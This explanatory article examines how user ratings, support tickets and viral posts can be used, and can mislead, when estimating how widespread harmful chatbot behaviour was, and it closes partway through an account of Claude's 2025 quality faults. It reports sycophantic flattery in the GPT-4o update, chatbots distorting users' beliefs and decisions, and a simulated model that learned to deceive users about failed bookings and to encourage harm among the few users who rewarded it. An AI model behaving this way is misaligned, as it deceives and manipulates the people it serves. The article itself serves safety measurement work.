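# User ratings, support tickets and viral screenshots as evidence of how widespread a harmful AI behavior was

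## What ratings, tickets and viral posts count, and what they leave out

User reports are the evidence that people volunteer when a chatbot or another AI product behaves harmfully. They take three main forms. A rating is a click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon, which many products place beside each answer. A support ticket is a message to the company's help desk. A viral post is a screenshot of a conversation, or a link to one, that a user publishes and many others share. When a product goes wrong, for instance after a faulty update, these reports usually arrive before any systematic study. Company staff, journalists and regulators use them to judge how many conversations the behavior occurred in and how many users encountered it.

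That number is the scale of the incident, meaning how many conversations or users the harmful behavior occurred in or affected while the incident lasted. Prevalence is the share of all conversations or all users for which it occurred. Converting one to the other requires a denominator, the total the count is divided by. It may be all conversations, all users or, as in Google's *AI Overviews*, a company post about errors in the AI summaries above its search results, all unique queries. The choice matters because 20,000 harmful conversations could come from 20,000 people with one each or 2,000 people with ten each, and nobody can convert a share of conversations into a share of users without knowing which.

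A harmful behavior can affect a tiny share of conversations and still occur thousands of times a day. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. In 0.076% of them, they found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because the chatbot had confirmed a delusion. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a round number they assume, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. They used a traffic sample, which is drawn at random from all use of a product, so they could count conversations that no user had complained about, which are missing from user reports.

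### From output to report

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, and it confidently and wrongly says yes. That conversation counts toward the scale of the incident as soon as the model produces the reply. But before anyone else can learn of it, the user has to read the reply, recognize that it is wrong, decide that reporting it is worth the effort or risk, and send or post the report, which someone then has to notice.

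Some products give users no way to rate their AI features. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no feedback tool for those features. Some others had the tool on their website but not in their mobile version.

A user who skims past a harmful reply, or believes it, has no reason to rate it badly, file a ticket or post a screenshot. When a reply flatters or misinforms, the harm is that the user believes it. Sharma and colleagues looked for users who had adopted a distorted belief with the chatbot's encouragement and then appeared to act on it. Most of those users said they still held the belief, and few expressed regret. The method captured only what people wrote in the same conversation, so some may have changed their minds later, but a user who has closed the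 chat seldom has a reason to reopen it and complain.

Other harms build up too slowly for any one moment to stand out. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, lists growing dependency and subtle persuasion among the harms that rarely produce a distinct event to report. The authors conclude that public incident collections probably undercount these harms. That is plausible, but they had no independent count to compare. Thumbs icons are also poorly suited to capturing these harms because they mostly apply to a single answer, and Frik and colleagues rarely found a way to rate a whole chat.

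If the user does find out, perhaps from a pharmacist, effort and risk affect each signal differently. Ratings can miss serious harm, though they should be the most complete record of the three because a thumbs-down takes only one click. When Frik and colleagues asked 13 eBay users to act out problems with a prototype, some of those with a serious scenario passed over the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report or a link to customer support, especially if they saw the thumbs as just a vote. The complaints were imagined and the group was small, so the test doesn't show how often this happens. Tickets take longer to write, so they probably leave out trivial complaints. Posting exposes the user's own conversation, so someone might share a ridiculous answer about cooking but keep a question about psychiatric medicines private. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification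 Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, put chatbot conversations about self-harm among the harms too diffuse, private or personal for individual reporting to capture.

A feedback form can fail to record what a complaint is about. The ready-made reasons that Frik and colleagues examined always covered quality, such as accuracy and tone, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content, which some products kept under a separate "Report" option. Their participants also disagreed about whether a thumbs up or down applied to the answer on the screen or to the feature as a whole. The user with the medicines may therefore click thumbs down without giving a reason, or tick "inaccurate", and the company can't distinguish that feedback from a complaint about a wrong football score.

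The last step is for someone to notice the report. A rating enters the company's records automatically but sits among thousands of others. A ticket needs a person to take it up. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a few users of AI companion apps said they were deflected, blamed or ignored when they tried to report harm. One recalled a lead developer telling complainants on a forum that they must have prompted the behavior themselves. A post needs an audience, and people like to be surprised. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that incidents that reach the press are likely to be surprising or controversial, and that only a very small fraction of those enter the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that draws almost entirely on English-language news.

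Epidemiologists draw the same attrition as a pyramid, with all infections at the base and reported cases at the tip. Siems and Münnich (2026), in *From case counts to probability sampling*, cite antibody surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic in which true infections often outnumbered reported cases by five or ten to one. The losses compound with each step. With invented figures, if 90% of users read the answer about the medicines, 25% of those readers recognize the error, 10% of those think it worth a click, and 90% of those find the icon and press it, about 2% of such conversations would end in a thumbs-down.

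### The reporting equation

That 2% is a reporting rate: the probability that a conversation containing the harmful behavior produces a report through a given channel. Ratings, tickets and posts each have their own. Conversations without the behavior produce reports too, because people also click thumbs-down on answers that are slow, dull, or correct and unwelcome. The probability that they do so is the background reporting rate. With N for the number of conversations, p for prevalence, r1 for the reporting rate and r0 for the background reporting rate,

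reports = N × [p × r1 + (1 − p) × r0]

The term p × r1 covers the harmful conversations and (1 − p) × r0 covers the rest. The invented example below uses thumbs-downs, with 10,000,000 conversations, a reporting rate (r1) of 2% and a background rate (r0) of 0.5%. The right-hand column doubles the share of harmful conversations (p) and keeps the other inputs the same.

| | Prevalence 0.2% | Prevalence 0.4% |
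|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Thumbs-downs from harmful conversations | 400 | 800 |
| Thumbs-downs from all other conversations | 49,900 | 49,800 |
| Total thumbs-downs | 50,300 | 50,600 |

Harmful conversations are four times as likely as others to draw a thumbs-down, but doubling their number raises the total number of thumbs-downs by only 0.6%. If users click independently of one another, two periods with the same prevalence would commonly differ by about 300 thumbs-downs by chance. Traffic growth of 0.6% would also raise the total to 50,600, as would an increase in the background rate from 0.5% to 0.503%, which a slightly slower server might cause.

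This is why a report count cannot give p on its own. The company knows N and the number of reports, which leaves one equation with three unknowns. An outsider who sees only the reports doesn't know N either. Mengesha and colleagues raise the same problem with public incident counts, which mix people's readiness to report, the amount of use and the frequency of harm per use. They separate the last two in an example about conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. These conversations grew from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, the number that ended with a chatbot encouraging the harm or failing to discourage it rose from roughly 2.4 million to 4 million, while the share fell from about 60% to about a third.

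With values for both reporting rates the equation can be turned around. If q is the number of reports divided by N, then

p = (q − r0) / (r1 − r0)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to correct a survey for the errors of a medical test. Here the reporting rate replaces the test's sensitivity (the chance that it detects a true case), and the background rate replaces its false positive rate. In the invented example, a thumbs-down has a sensitivity of 2%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to 225 pregnant women in an East African study, 12 of whom had a positive rapid HIV test, a raw prevalence of 5.3%. The test detected about 94% of true cases and gave a false positive for about 3% of uninfected women. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error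 of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

A small error in the assumed background rate can then produce a large error in the estimated prevalence. With the true values, 50,300 thumbs-downs give the correct prevalence of 0.2%. An analyst who assumes a background rate of 0.45% when it is really 0.5% gets 3.4%, or some 340,000 harmful conversations where there were 20,000. If the analyst assumes 0.51%, the estimated prevalence is negative. Edwards and colleagues treat an impossible result like this as proof that the assumed rates do not fit the data, but this check does not catch a background rate that is set too low, because the resulting prevalence is inflated but still possible.

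When r1 equals r0, harmful and harmless conversations draw reports equally often, so the count is the same at any prevalence and the formula fails because it divides by zero. People may also enjoy the harmful behavior, which can make r1 lower than r0. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes trials of an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and many users in those trials apparently liked it. If r1 is 0.3% in the example, doubling the number of harmful conversations lowers the total from 49,960 thumbs-downs to 49,920. The formula still works in that case if the analyst knows both rates.

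r1 and r0 are hard to estimate. Someone must check a set of conversations for the behavior, including conversations that nobody reported, and see which of them drew reports. If the company does this with a random sample of traffic from the incident, it can estimate p directly from the sample and hardly needs the thumbs-downs. It can avoid that work by using rates from an earlier period or another product, but only if those rates still hold, and an incident might change them.

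Tickets and posts seem more useful than ratings because people can read them and discard the irrelevant ones. The background rate then includes only mistaken or fabricated claims of the harm in question. Even if that rate were zero, r1, the rate at which harmful conversations are reported, would still be unknown. Four hundred valid tickets imply 20,000 harmful conversations if the reporting rate is 2%, and 200,000 if it is 0.2%. Real rates may be far lower for channels that depend on the press. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were 4 million harmful self-harm conversations in 2025, but they found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database, only six of which concerned individual people. The estimate is rough because it extends OpenAI's published figures to every other company's chatbots, but even a tenth of it would far exceed the number of entries. They treat such entries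 as a lower bound on the true harm.

### Detecting a problem and measuring it

Reports can still reveal that a problem exists. If the chatbot really did approve the two medicines, one report with the full conversation attached is enough to establish that it can, and the company can start looking for the cause. The exact reporting rate doesn't matter for detection, as long as some users report the problem and someone pays attention. Reports are also a good place to look for harmful conversations. In the example, 400 of the 50,300 conversations with a thumbs-down are harmful, or about one in 126, compared with one in 500 of all conversations.

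Medicine regulators use adverse-event reports to spot possible risks, but not to estimate how common those risks are. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced its new system for these reports in 2026, it said they help identify potential safety signals, such as clusters that might point to an unknown risk. Alongside its public dashboard of the reports, FDA warns that they cannot be used to estimate how often an event occurs, that many are duplicates, and that submitting a report does not verify it. FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* adds that publicity and the length of time a product has been on the market can affect whether people report an event. Similarly, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) looks for early warning signs in 185 accounts from people who came forward about mental health harms, and expressly declines to estimate prevalence.

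Siems and Münnich tested both tasks on a simulated epidemic in two German districts. Case reports could pick up isolated infections while the disease was rare. Once prevalence passed about 3–5%, estimates from those reports became unstable and biased, even after statistical correction, and only random sampling gave valid figures. That threshold comes from a disease resembling COVID-19 and should not be applied to chatbots. Their warning that random sampling of rare cases needs impractically large samples also needs qualifying for chatbots. Swabbing everyone in a large sample is expensive, but a company that stores its conversations can have a model read a million of them, as Sharma and colleagues did.

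More reports do not remove the bias. With ten times the traffic, the invented example would have 503,000 thumbs-downs, and chance would matter much less. The analyst who believes the background rate is 0.45% would still estimate a prevalence of 3.4%, seventeen times the true value, but with a narrower margin of error.

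## Reading thumbs-down rates

Thumbs clicks look more like a statistic than tickets or posts do, because the company can divide them by the number of conversations each day. The thumbs-down rate is thumbs-downs divided by all conversations or all replies. The positivity rate is the share of rated conversations with a thumbs-up. Both come from the few users who rate, and reflect what those users thought when they clicked.

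### What a click records

If a chatbot tells a user that it has booked a table, the user may reasonably click thumbs-up before finding out whether the booking exists. If it doesn't, the thumbs-up stays in the company's records unless the user goes back and changes it.

Products also differ in what they ask people to rate. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a tool that collects people's chats with language models and lets them rate each reply as it arrives or the whole conversation afterward. A thumbs-down on a conversation of forty replies doesn't show which reply failed. A single score can also leave out complaints the user made along the way. In the Alexa Prize, a competition among chatbots on Amazon's voice assistant, users scored a whole conversation by how much they would like to speak with the bot again. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) found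 no correlation between those scores and the feedback users voiced during the chat.

Most thumbs-downs may be about ordinary failures rather than harmful behavior. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) analyzes 227,637 conversations with a deployed chatbot, in which users gave 2.2% of its replies a thumbs-down. They marked 1.04% of replies as nonsensical and 0.85% as off topic, but only 0.1% as inappropriate. Chatbots make more sense now, so the proportions have probably changed. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how feedback breaks down in everyday chatbot use, cites earlier findings that such clicks and short comments are sparse and noisy, and mostly show only whether the user accepted or rejected a reply.

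### How many people rate

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. Their random sample of 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations, with some 36,000 turns in total. The developers rated about 200 turns (0.6%), across 2% of conversations. They all used the assistant regularly at work, so these rates may not apply to the public. For chatbots in general, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites earlier work in which 1–3% of users gave feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

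Some products have much higher rating rates. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 31% of users rated something and 19% of conversations contained a rating, although users rated fewer than 5% of replies. All three percentages describe the same clicks, so a rating rate means little unless it is clear whether it counts users, conversations or replies. Asking people directly also increases ratings. *Sounding Board* (2018), a paper on an Alexa Prize chatbot, reports that 43% of 160,210 conversations got a score when the device asked for one at the end. But people tire of such requests, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* cites research in which frequent requests lowered satisfaction.

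Users who don't rate a response may still be dissatisfied with it. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect approval or frustration in what the developers typed next. The model labeled about 7% of turns as negative, more than ten times the share that got a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 85% of the model's negative labels.

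The 2023 chatbot data give a rough estimate of the share of bad replies that users report. Crowdworkers judged 6,207 replies that users hadn't rated and found 82.5% good. If that sample was typical, users left about 460,000 bad replies unrated. They gave about 60,000 thumbs-downs, so even if every one marked a bad reply, they flagged at most about 12% of the bad replies. These users rated unusually often and could probably tell when a reply was nonsense. The reporting rate could be far lower for plausible falsehoods on a product where few people rate replies.

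These studies show little about who the raters are. *Sounding Board* found that more extraverted users gave somewhat higher scores (a correlation of about 0.2), but that doesn't show who chooses to give a score. Sharma and colleagues warn that Claude users who rate may differ systematically from those who don't, but they don't describe how. A pollster with too many older respondents can correct for this by giving each of them less weight, but a company can't make a similar correction until it knows how its raters differ from other users.

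### When users like the harmful answer

The best evidence that ratings can favor harmful conversations comes from an Anthropic study that classified 1.5 million Claude conversations. Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which takes three forms. A chatbot may distort a user's beliefs about reality. It may make value judgments for the user, as when a user lets it decide whether a partner is a bad person. Or it may take over actions that ought to reflect the user's own values, such as writing every message in a courtship.

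The classification had two steps. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each form. On a test set, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, and the first step kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. "Within one level" is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a mild case graded as moderate counts as agreement.

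For conversations graded moderate or severe, the larger model also checked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, which the researchers call actualized disempowerment. This covers users who acted on a distorted belief and users who regretted sending a message that Claude had written. In the general traffic, the study detected actualized distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, of actions in 0.018%, and of value judgments in none.

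The researchers applied the same classification to 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up. For all three forms of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the overall sample. The researchers report consistent patterns across topics, so this probably isn't only because harmful conversations cluster in subjects that people rate generously.

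When harm was actualized, ratings varied with the type of distortion. Conversations in which users had adopted a distorted belief were still rated positively more often than conversations overall, but those with actualized distortions of value judgments or actions were rated positively much less often. The researchers explain that users in the latter cases had often voiced regret, while people who adopt a false belief may never notice. This seems right, but the low ratings are partly a result of the method. A classifier that identifies a harmful action by the user's regret will mostly find unhappy users, and it will miss someone who sent a message the chatbot wrote and was pleased with it. The result therefore doesn't show that users generally give low ratings to a chatbot that takes over their decisions.

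Sharma and colleagues describe other limits. Claude's users rate a single reply, but the study classified the whole conversation up to that point and applied the rating to all of it. A user may have liked the last reply and disliked one from an hour earlier. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, so the data can't show that they preferred the harmful one. The researchers argue that if users had noticed the problem and disliked it, they would naturally have given lower ratings. That is a fair reading, and it is enough to show that a high rate of positive ratings isn't evidence that harm is absent.

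The study also can't say whether harmful conversations draw fewer thumbs-downs than others, because it began with conversations that users had already rated. The thumbs-down rate depends on how many people rate as well as on what they think:

thumbs-down rate = share of conversations rated × (1 − positivity rate)

With invented figures, a higher positivity rate among harmful conversations can go with a lower thumbs-down rate or a higher one.

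| | Share rated | Positivity rate | Thumbs-down rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other conversations | 2.5% | 80% | 0.5% |
| Harmful conversations, if users rate them equally often | 2.5% | 88% | 0.3% |
| Harmful conversations, if users rate them twice as often | 5% | 88% | 0.6% |

If users give a thumbs-down to only 0.3% of harmful conversations, as in the second row, the total number of thumbs-downs falls as harmful conversations become more common. In the running example of 10,000,000 conversations, doubling the number of harmful ones removes only 40 thumbs-downs, which nobody would notice. But if the behavior spread to half of all conversations, as it might after an update that changed the chatbot's tone everywhere, the total would fall from about 50,000 to 40,000. The company would see a 20% drop in thumbs-downs and might well mistake it for a success.

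### Trends among people who rate

The Claude feedback data can mislead in a similar way. The positivity rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, so a manager who followed only the thumbs ratings would have seen steady improvement. But the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also rose over the whole period, most sharply around June 2025.

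It would be just as risky to conclude that the harm was spreading among Claude's users in general. Sharma and colleagues list several possible causes of the rise, including a change in who rates conversations. They suggest that as models improve, fewer people have a basic failure to complain about, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the ratings. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are harmful and 400 of the others are complaints about broken code. Once the company fixes the problem and those complaints stop, 20 of 600 are harmful, and the share rises from 2% to 3.3% even though the number of harmful conversations is the same. Software conversations did become a smaller part of the real feedback data, but disempowerment potential also rose within the six topics where it was most common, so the mix of topics can't explain the whole rise.

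Users may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took months, and the researchers do not attribute it to any single cause.

The rate of a harmful behavior in rated conversations is no safer a guide to how widespread it is than the trend in that rate. Actualized distortion of beliefs reached about 1% of rated conversations in August 2025, about twenty times the 0.048% in general traffic that December. The researchers warn against comparing the two datasets directly, and the months differ, so the ratio doesn't measure how much ratings exaggerate the problem. But anyone who applied the 1% rate to all of Claude's conversations could have overestimated the scale many times over.

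### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and were compared with people on another version. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product. The results were good, and so were most of its tests on prepared prompts. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results and released the update.

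The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, after monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback, OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. User feedback may therefore have helped to catch the problem as well as to hide it. OpenAI doesn't say whether this feedback was thumbs ratings, written complaints or public posts.

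A bigger A/B test would probably not have prevented the launch. The test seems to have measured approval correctly, since users did like the model, and adding participants would only have made that measurement more precise. OpenAI's mistake was to treat approval as a measure of whether the behavior was acceptable. It now says it will block a launch over problems like this even when A/B results look good.

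Thumbs ratings had also played a part in making the model sycophantic. Training pushes a model toward answers that score well on measures called reward signals, and the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Training on thumbs ratings also makes them a poor test of the result, because the positivity rate should rise whether the answers have become more useful or merely more pleasing.

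Simulations suggest that training on user ratings can teach a model harmful behavior that users reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users played by other language models. In one task, the booking system failed but the simulated user couldn't see the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In therapy-like chats, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted to hear that. In one version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, and the model had notes about each user's character. It learned to recognize the 2% and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

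An overall thumbs-down rate would be nearly useless for detecting such a model, because most users get normal answers and the targeted ones approve of theirs. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also missed the 2% version. The researchers had instructed the simulated users to react this way, so the results show what a model can learn from such people but don't measure how many there are. Williams and colleagues argue only that the reactions are plausible for some minority of real users.

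### How much self-selection can distort a rate

Meng's identity, named after the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, gives the error that arises when people choose whether to be counted:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the average among rated conversations minus the average among all conversations. The share of conversations that users rate is f. The standard deviation of the quantity being measured is σ, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. The correlation between being rated and that quantity is ρ, which would be close to zero if the rated conversations were selected at random.

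The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Let R be 1 if a conversation was rated and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the user was satisfied and 0 if not. The average of Y among rated conversations differs from the overall average by the covariance of R and Y divided by f. The covariance is ρ times the product of the standard deviations of R and Y, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula.

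Suppose another product also has 10,000,000 conversations, half of which satisfy the user, and that users rate 50,000 of them, up or down. Then f is 0.5% and σ is 0.5. If ρ is only 0.01, the error is 0.01 × 14.1 × 0.5, or about 7 percentage points. A small difference in how often satisfied and dissatisfied users rate is enough to cause this. Satisfied users rate 0.57% of their conversations and dissatisfied users rate 0.43%, which gives about 28,500 thumbs-ups and 21,500 thumbs-downs. The positivity rate is 57% when the true figure is 50%.

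The 50,000 ratings are about as accurate as a random sample of about 50 conversations, which would typically also be off by 7 points. But the ratings are more misleading, because an analyst who treats them as a random sample will report a margin of error of less than half a point.

The relative distortion can be larger for a rare behavior. Suppose reviewers search the 50,000 rated conversations for a harmful behavior whose true prevalence is 0.2%. With the same f and ρ, they would find it in about 0.83% of the rated conversations, about four times the true share. This happens if users rate about 2.1% of the harmful conversations and 0.5% of the others.

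The identity is exact, but it can't correct the rate by itself, because nobody can calculate ρ without knowing something about the unrated conversations. For example, if satisfied users click up and dissatisfied users click down, Claude's 79.8% positivity rate could result from about 91% of conversations satisfying the user, with dissatisfied users two and a half times as likely to rate, or from about 61%, with satisfied users two and a half times as likely to rate.

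In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested several statistical corrections on data where they knew the answer. They took about 10,000 chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already scored and simulated users who rated some of them. Within a topic, dissatisfied users could be up to ten times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. Of all the answers, 62.5% were good, but only 26% of the simulated ratings were positive. Weighting each topic by its share of all conversations raised the estimate to between 36% and 38%. This corrects for users rating some topics more often than others, such as coding more than recipes, but unhappy users are still overrepresented within each topic. When the researchers made the chance of rating depend only on topic, the same methods came within one percentage point of the true rate.

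Their best method gave 55%, with an uncertainty range of 38% to 72%. It relied on assumptions about how often people click, including that dissatisfied users are typically 1.5 to 6 times as likely to click as satisfied ones. That may be reasonable for broken code, but for a flattering chatbot it would raise an estimate of quality that was already too high.

### Comparisons that still work

A thumbs-down rate is more useful for comparing two versions of a product than for measuring either one. If people's rating habits are the same for both, the background cancels out of the reporting equation:

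difference in thumbs-down rates = difference in prevalence × (r1 − r0)

If harmful conversations draw thumbs-downs more often than others, the version with the higher thumbs-down rate has a larger share of harmful conversations. The company still can't tell how much larger without knowing how often each kind of conversation gets a thumbs-down.

Users' rating habits must actually be the same for both versions. To help ensure this, the company can randomly assign users to the versions over the same days and keep the buttons, their position and any requests for feedback identical. It also has to consider whether the new version changes how readily people click, perhaps because its answers are slower or its tone is warmer. The GPT-4o update would have failed this test. If the company trained only one version on thumbs ratings, a lower thumbs-down rate for that version is weak evidence that it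 is less harmful.

Detecting small differences in prevalence also takes a great deal of traffic. With the original reporting rates of 2% and 0.5%, a rise in prevalence from 0.2% to 0.4% changes the thumbs-down rate from 0.503% to 0.506%. Each version would need about 45 million conversations for that difference to reach twice its standard error, so an A/B test on a small number of users would miss it.

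Splitting the rate by topic can make the same harm much easier to see. Suppose all 20,000 harmful conversations are about medicines, and users have 200,000 conversations on that subject. Without the harmful behavior, these would draw about 1,000 thumbs-downs. With it they draw 1,300, and chance would commonly account for a difference of only about 50. The same 300 extra clicks raise the count for the whole product by 0.6%. Real use is also uneven across topics. In the Claude traffic that Sharma and colleagues studied, software development made up about 40% of conversations, so an overall rate would depend heavily on how well the coding went. Fewer than 1% of those conversations had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

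To calculate rates by topic, the company has to sort all its conversations, including those that nobody rated. It should compare each topic with its own past, because people may rate medical advice and code differently even when both are equally good. If it follows 200 topics, about five will rise by more than two standard errors by chance in each comparison, so someone has to read the conversations before the company announces a problem. The method still depends on users disliking the harm. If the medicine answers were wrong but reassuring, and drew thumbs-downs at 0.3%, the topic's thumbs-downs would fall from 1,000 to 960, and nobody would have a reason to look.

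## Reading support tickets and complaint counts

Unlike a thumbs-down, a support ticket usually describes what went wrong, and the company can often find the conversation itself. Ticket counts are harder to interpret because they depend on which users knew where to complain and thought it was worth the effort.

### How a ticket comes to exist

Complaint counts depend partly on whether users know where to complain. In October 2025, OpenAI engineers investigated complaints that their coding agent, Codex, was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how they improved its feedback command, tried to make it better known, and were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. An analyst who compared that figure with an earlier month's would be measuring changes to the feedback command as much as changes in Codex.

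Medical staff also report more when prompted. In *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, researchers randomly chose one of three medical centers for a campaign of posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders about reporting the side effects of medicines. During the campaign, the odds of a report were about 74 times as high there as at the other two centers. That figure is very uncertain (the confidence interval runs from 21 to 260), and the effect faded as the study went on. It is much more likely that staff reported more often than that patients became so much sicker.

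Filing a ticket also takes work. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a support representative asked a user to reproduce the problem in a new chat, copy the session ID, send the details through the feedback command, open a support request with the ID and a summary, and post the case number in the thread. A developer with a broken program might do all of that, but many people with a behavioral complaint would get stuck at the first step, because a chatbot that gave dangerous advice once may not give it again.

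A count of support tickets leaves out reports that users send elsewhere. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI's executives were getting emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*.

Paying customers have an extra reason to write in because they may want a refund, and business customers often have a named contact who will answer. Ticket counts also weight people unevenly. If an administrator files one ticket for a firm where 300 of 5,000 employees saw the fault, and one angry customer files six about a single reply, a raw count gives that customer six times the weight of the firm.

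Help desks sort tickets into categories that, like the ready-made reasons on rating forms, fit behavioral harms poorly. The improved Codex form offered "bug", "good result", "bad result" and "other", with a box for free text. Someone whom a chatbot had flattered into quitting a job could reasonably pick any of the last three. Tickets about an ordinary bug can also be split between categories. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a bug that made the company's coding tool keep discarding the model's earlier reasoning. Some users complained that the tool had become forgetful, and others that they were hitting their usage limits too soon. Anthropic believes the same bug caused both complaints, though the second looks like a billing problem. Searching the text of all tickets is therefore safer than counting one category.

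### From tickets to dated cases

Analysts should remove duplicate tickets before counting. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a methods guide for drug-safety data, recommends doing this before the analysis begins. If one user files two tickets about the same reply, they count as one case. If the tickets are about separate conversations, they count as two conversations but one user, so the analyst needs to keep both totals. Tickets from two users with the same symptom remain two cases, even if the help desk has merged them into one "issue" for the engineers.

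The period searched also affects the count after duplicates are removed. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) kept only the earliest report about each patient within the dates they were searching. A patient with reports in 2008 and 2010 would count once in a search of all years and once in a search of 2010 alone. If an analyst removes duplicate tickets the same way, the same user can count in more than one month, so the monthly counts can add up to more than the total for the incident.

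Next, staff should find each reported conversation in the logs and check that the model produced the output. They won't be able to check some conversations because the user has deleted them or privacy rules prevent access, and they should count those tickets separately. If staff can check 300 of 400 tickets and confirm 240, the number of valid tickets is between 240 and 340, depending on how many of the other 100 are valid. Dropping those 100 would exclude the customers with the strictest privacy terms.

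Each confirmed case then gets the date of the output, not the date of the complaint. A user may complain three weeks after the conversation, perhaps prompted by a news story, so counting complaints by arrival date would put the harm in the wrong week.

The analyst can then compare the count with the normal level of complaints. If a help desk gets 400 tickets about wrong answers in an ordinary week, chance alone would commonly move the number by about 20, and holidays, product launches and growth in traffic will move it further. The Codex team noted that more people were using the product, and using it more often, during the weeks when complaints rose. Dividing tickets by the number of conversations corrects for growth, but only if staff have cleaned the counts for ordinary weeks in the same way as those for incident weeks.

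Finally, the analyst should mark the date of first publicity, which may be well before the company's announcement. When Claude's answers deteriorated in August 2025, developers were posting examples on Reddit, X and YouTube by late August, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic's public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), first described the causes on September 9. An analyst who took September 9 as the start of publicity would count more than a week of complaints prompted by publicity as spontaneous.

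### Claude's quality problems in August and September 2025

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published by Anthropic, attributes that incident to three faults in the systems that run Claude. Users got weaker answers, broken code and stray foreign characters, which are problems of quality rather than harmful conduct. The incident is still useful here because Anthropic published measured shares of affected requests along with a description of how the complaints had looked before it knew the cause, and outsiders seldom get both.

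The first fault began on August 5, when some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured these servers for an upcoming feature that would let the model take in up to a million tokens (pieces of words) at once. At first, the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share of requests affected then varied widely by hour and platform.

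| Where and when | Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers |
|---|---|
| Initially, from August 5 | about 0.8% |
| Worst hour, on August 31 | 16% |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak, from August 12 | 0.18% |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI, August 27 to September 16 | less than 0.0004% |

The second fault began on August 25 with a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The model occasionally produced words that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, but not customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms.

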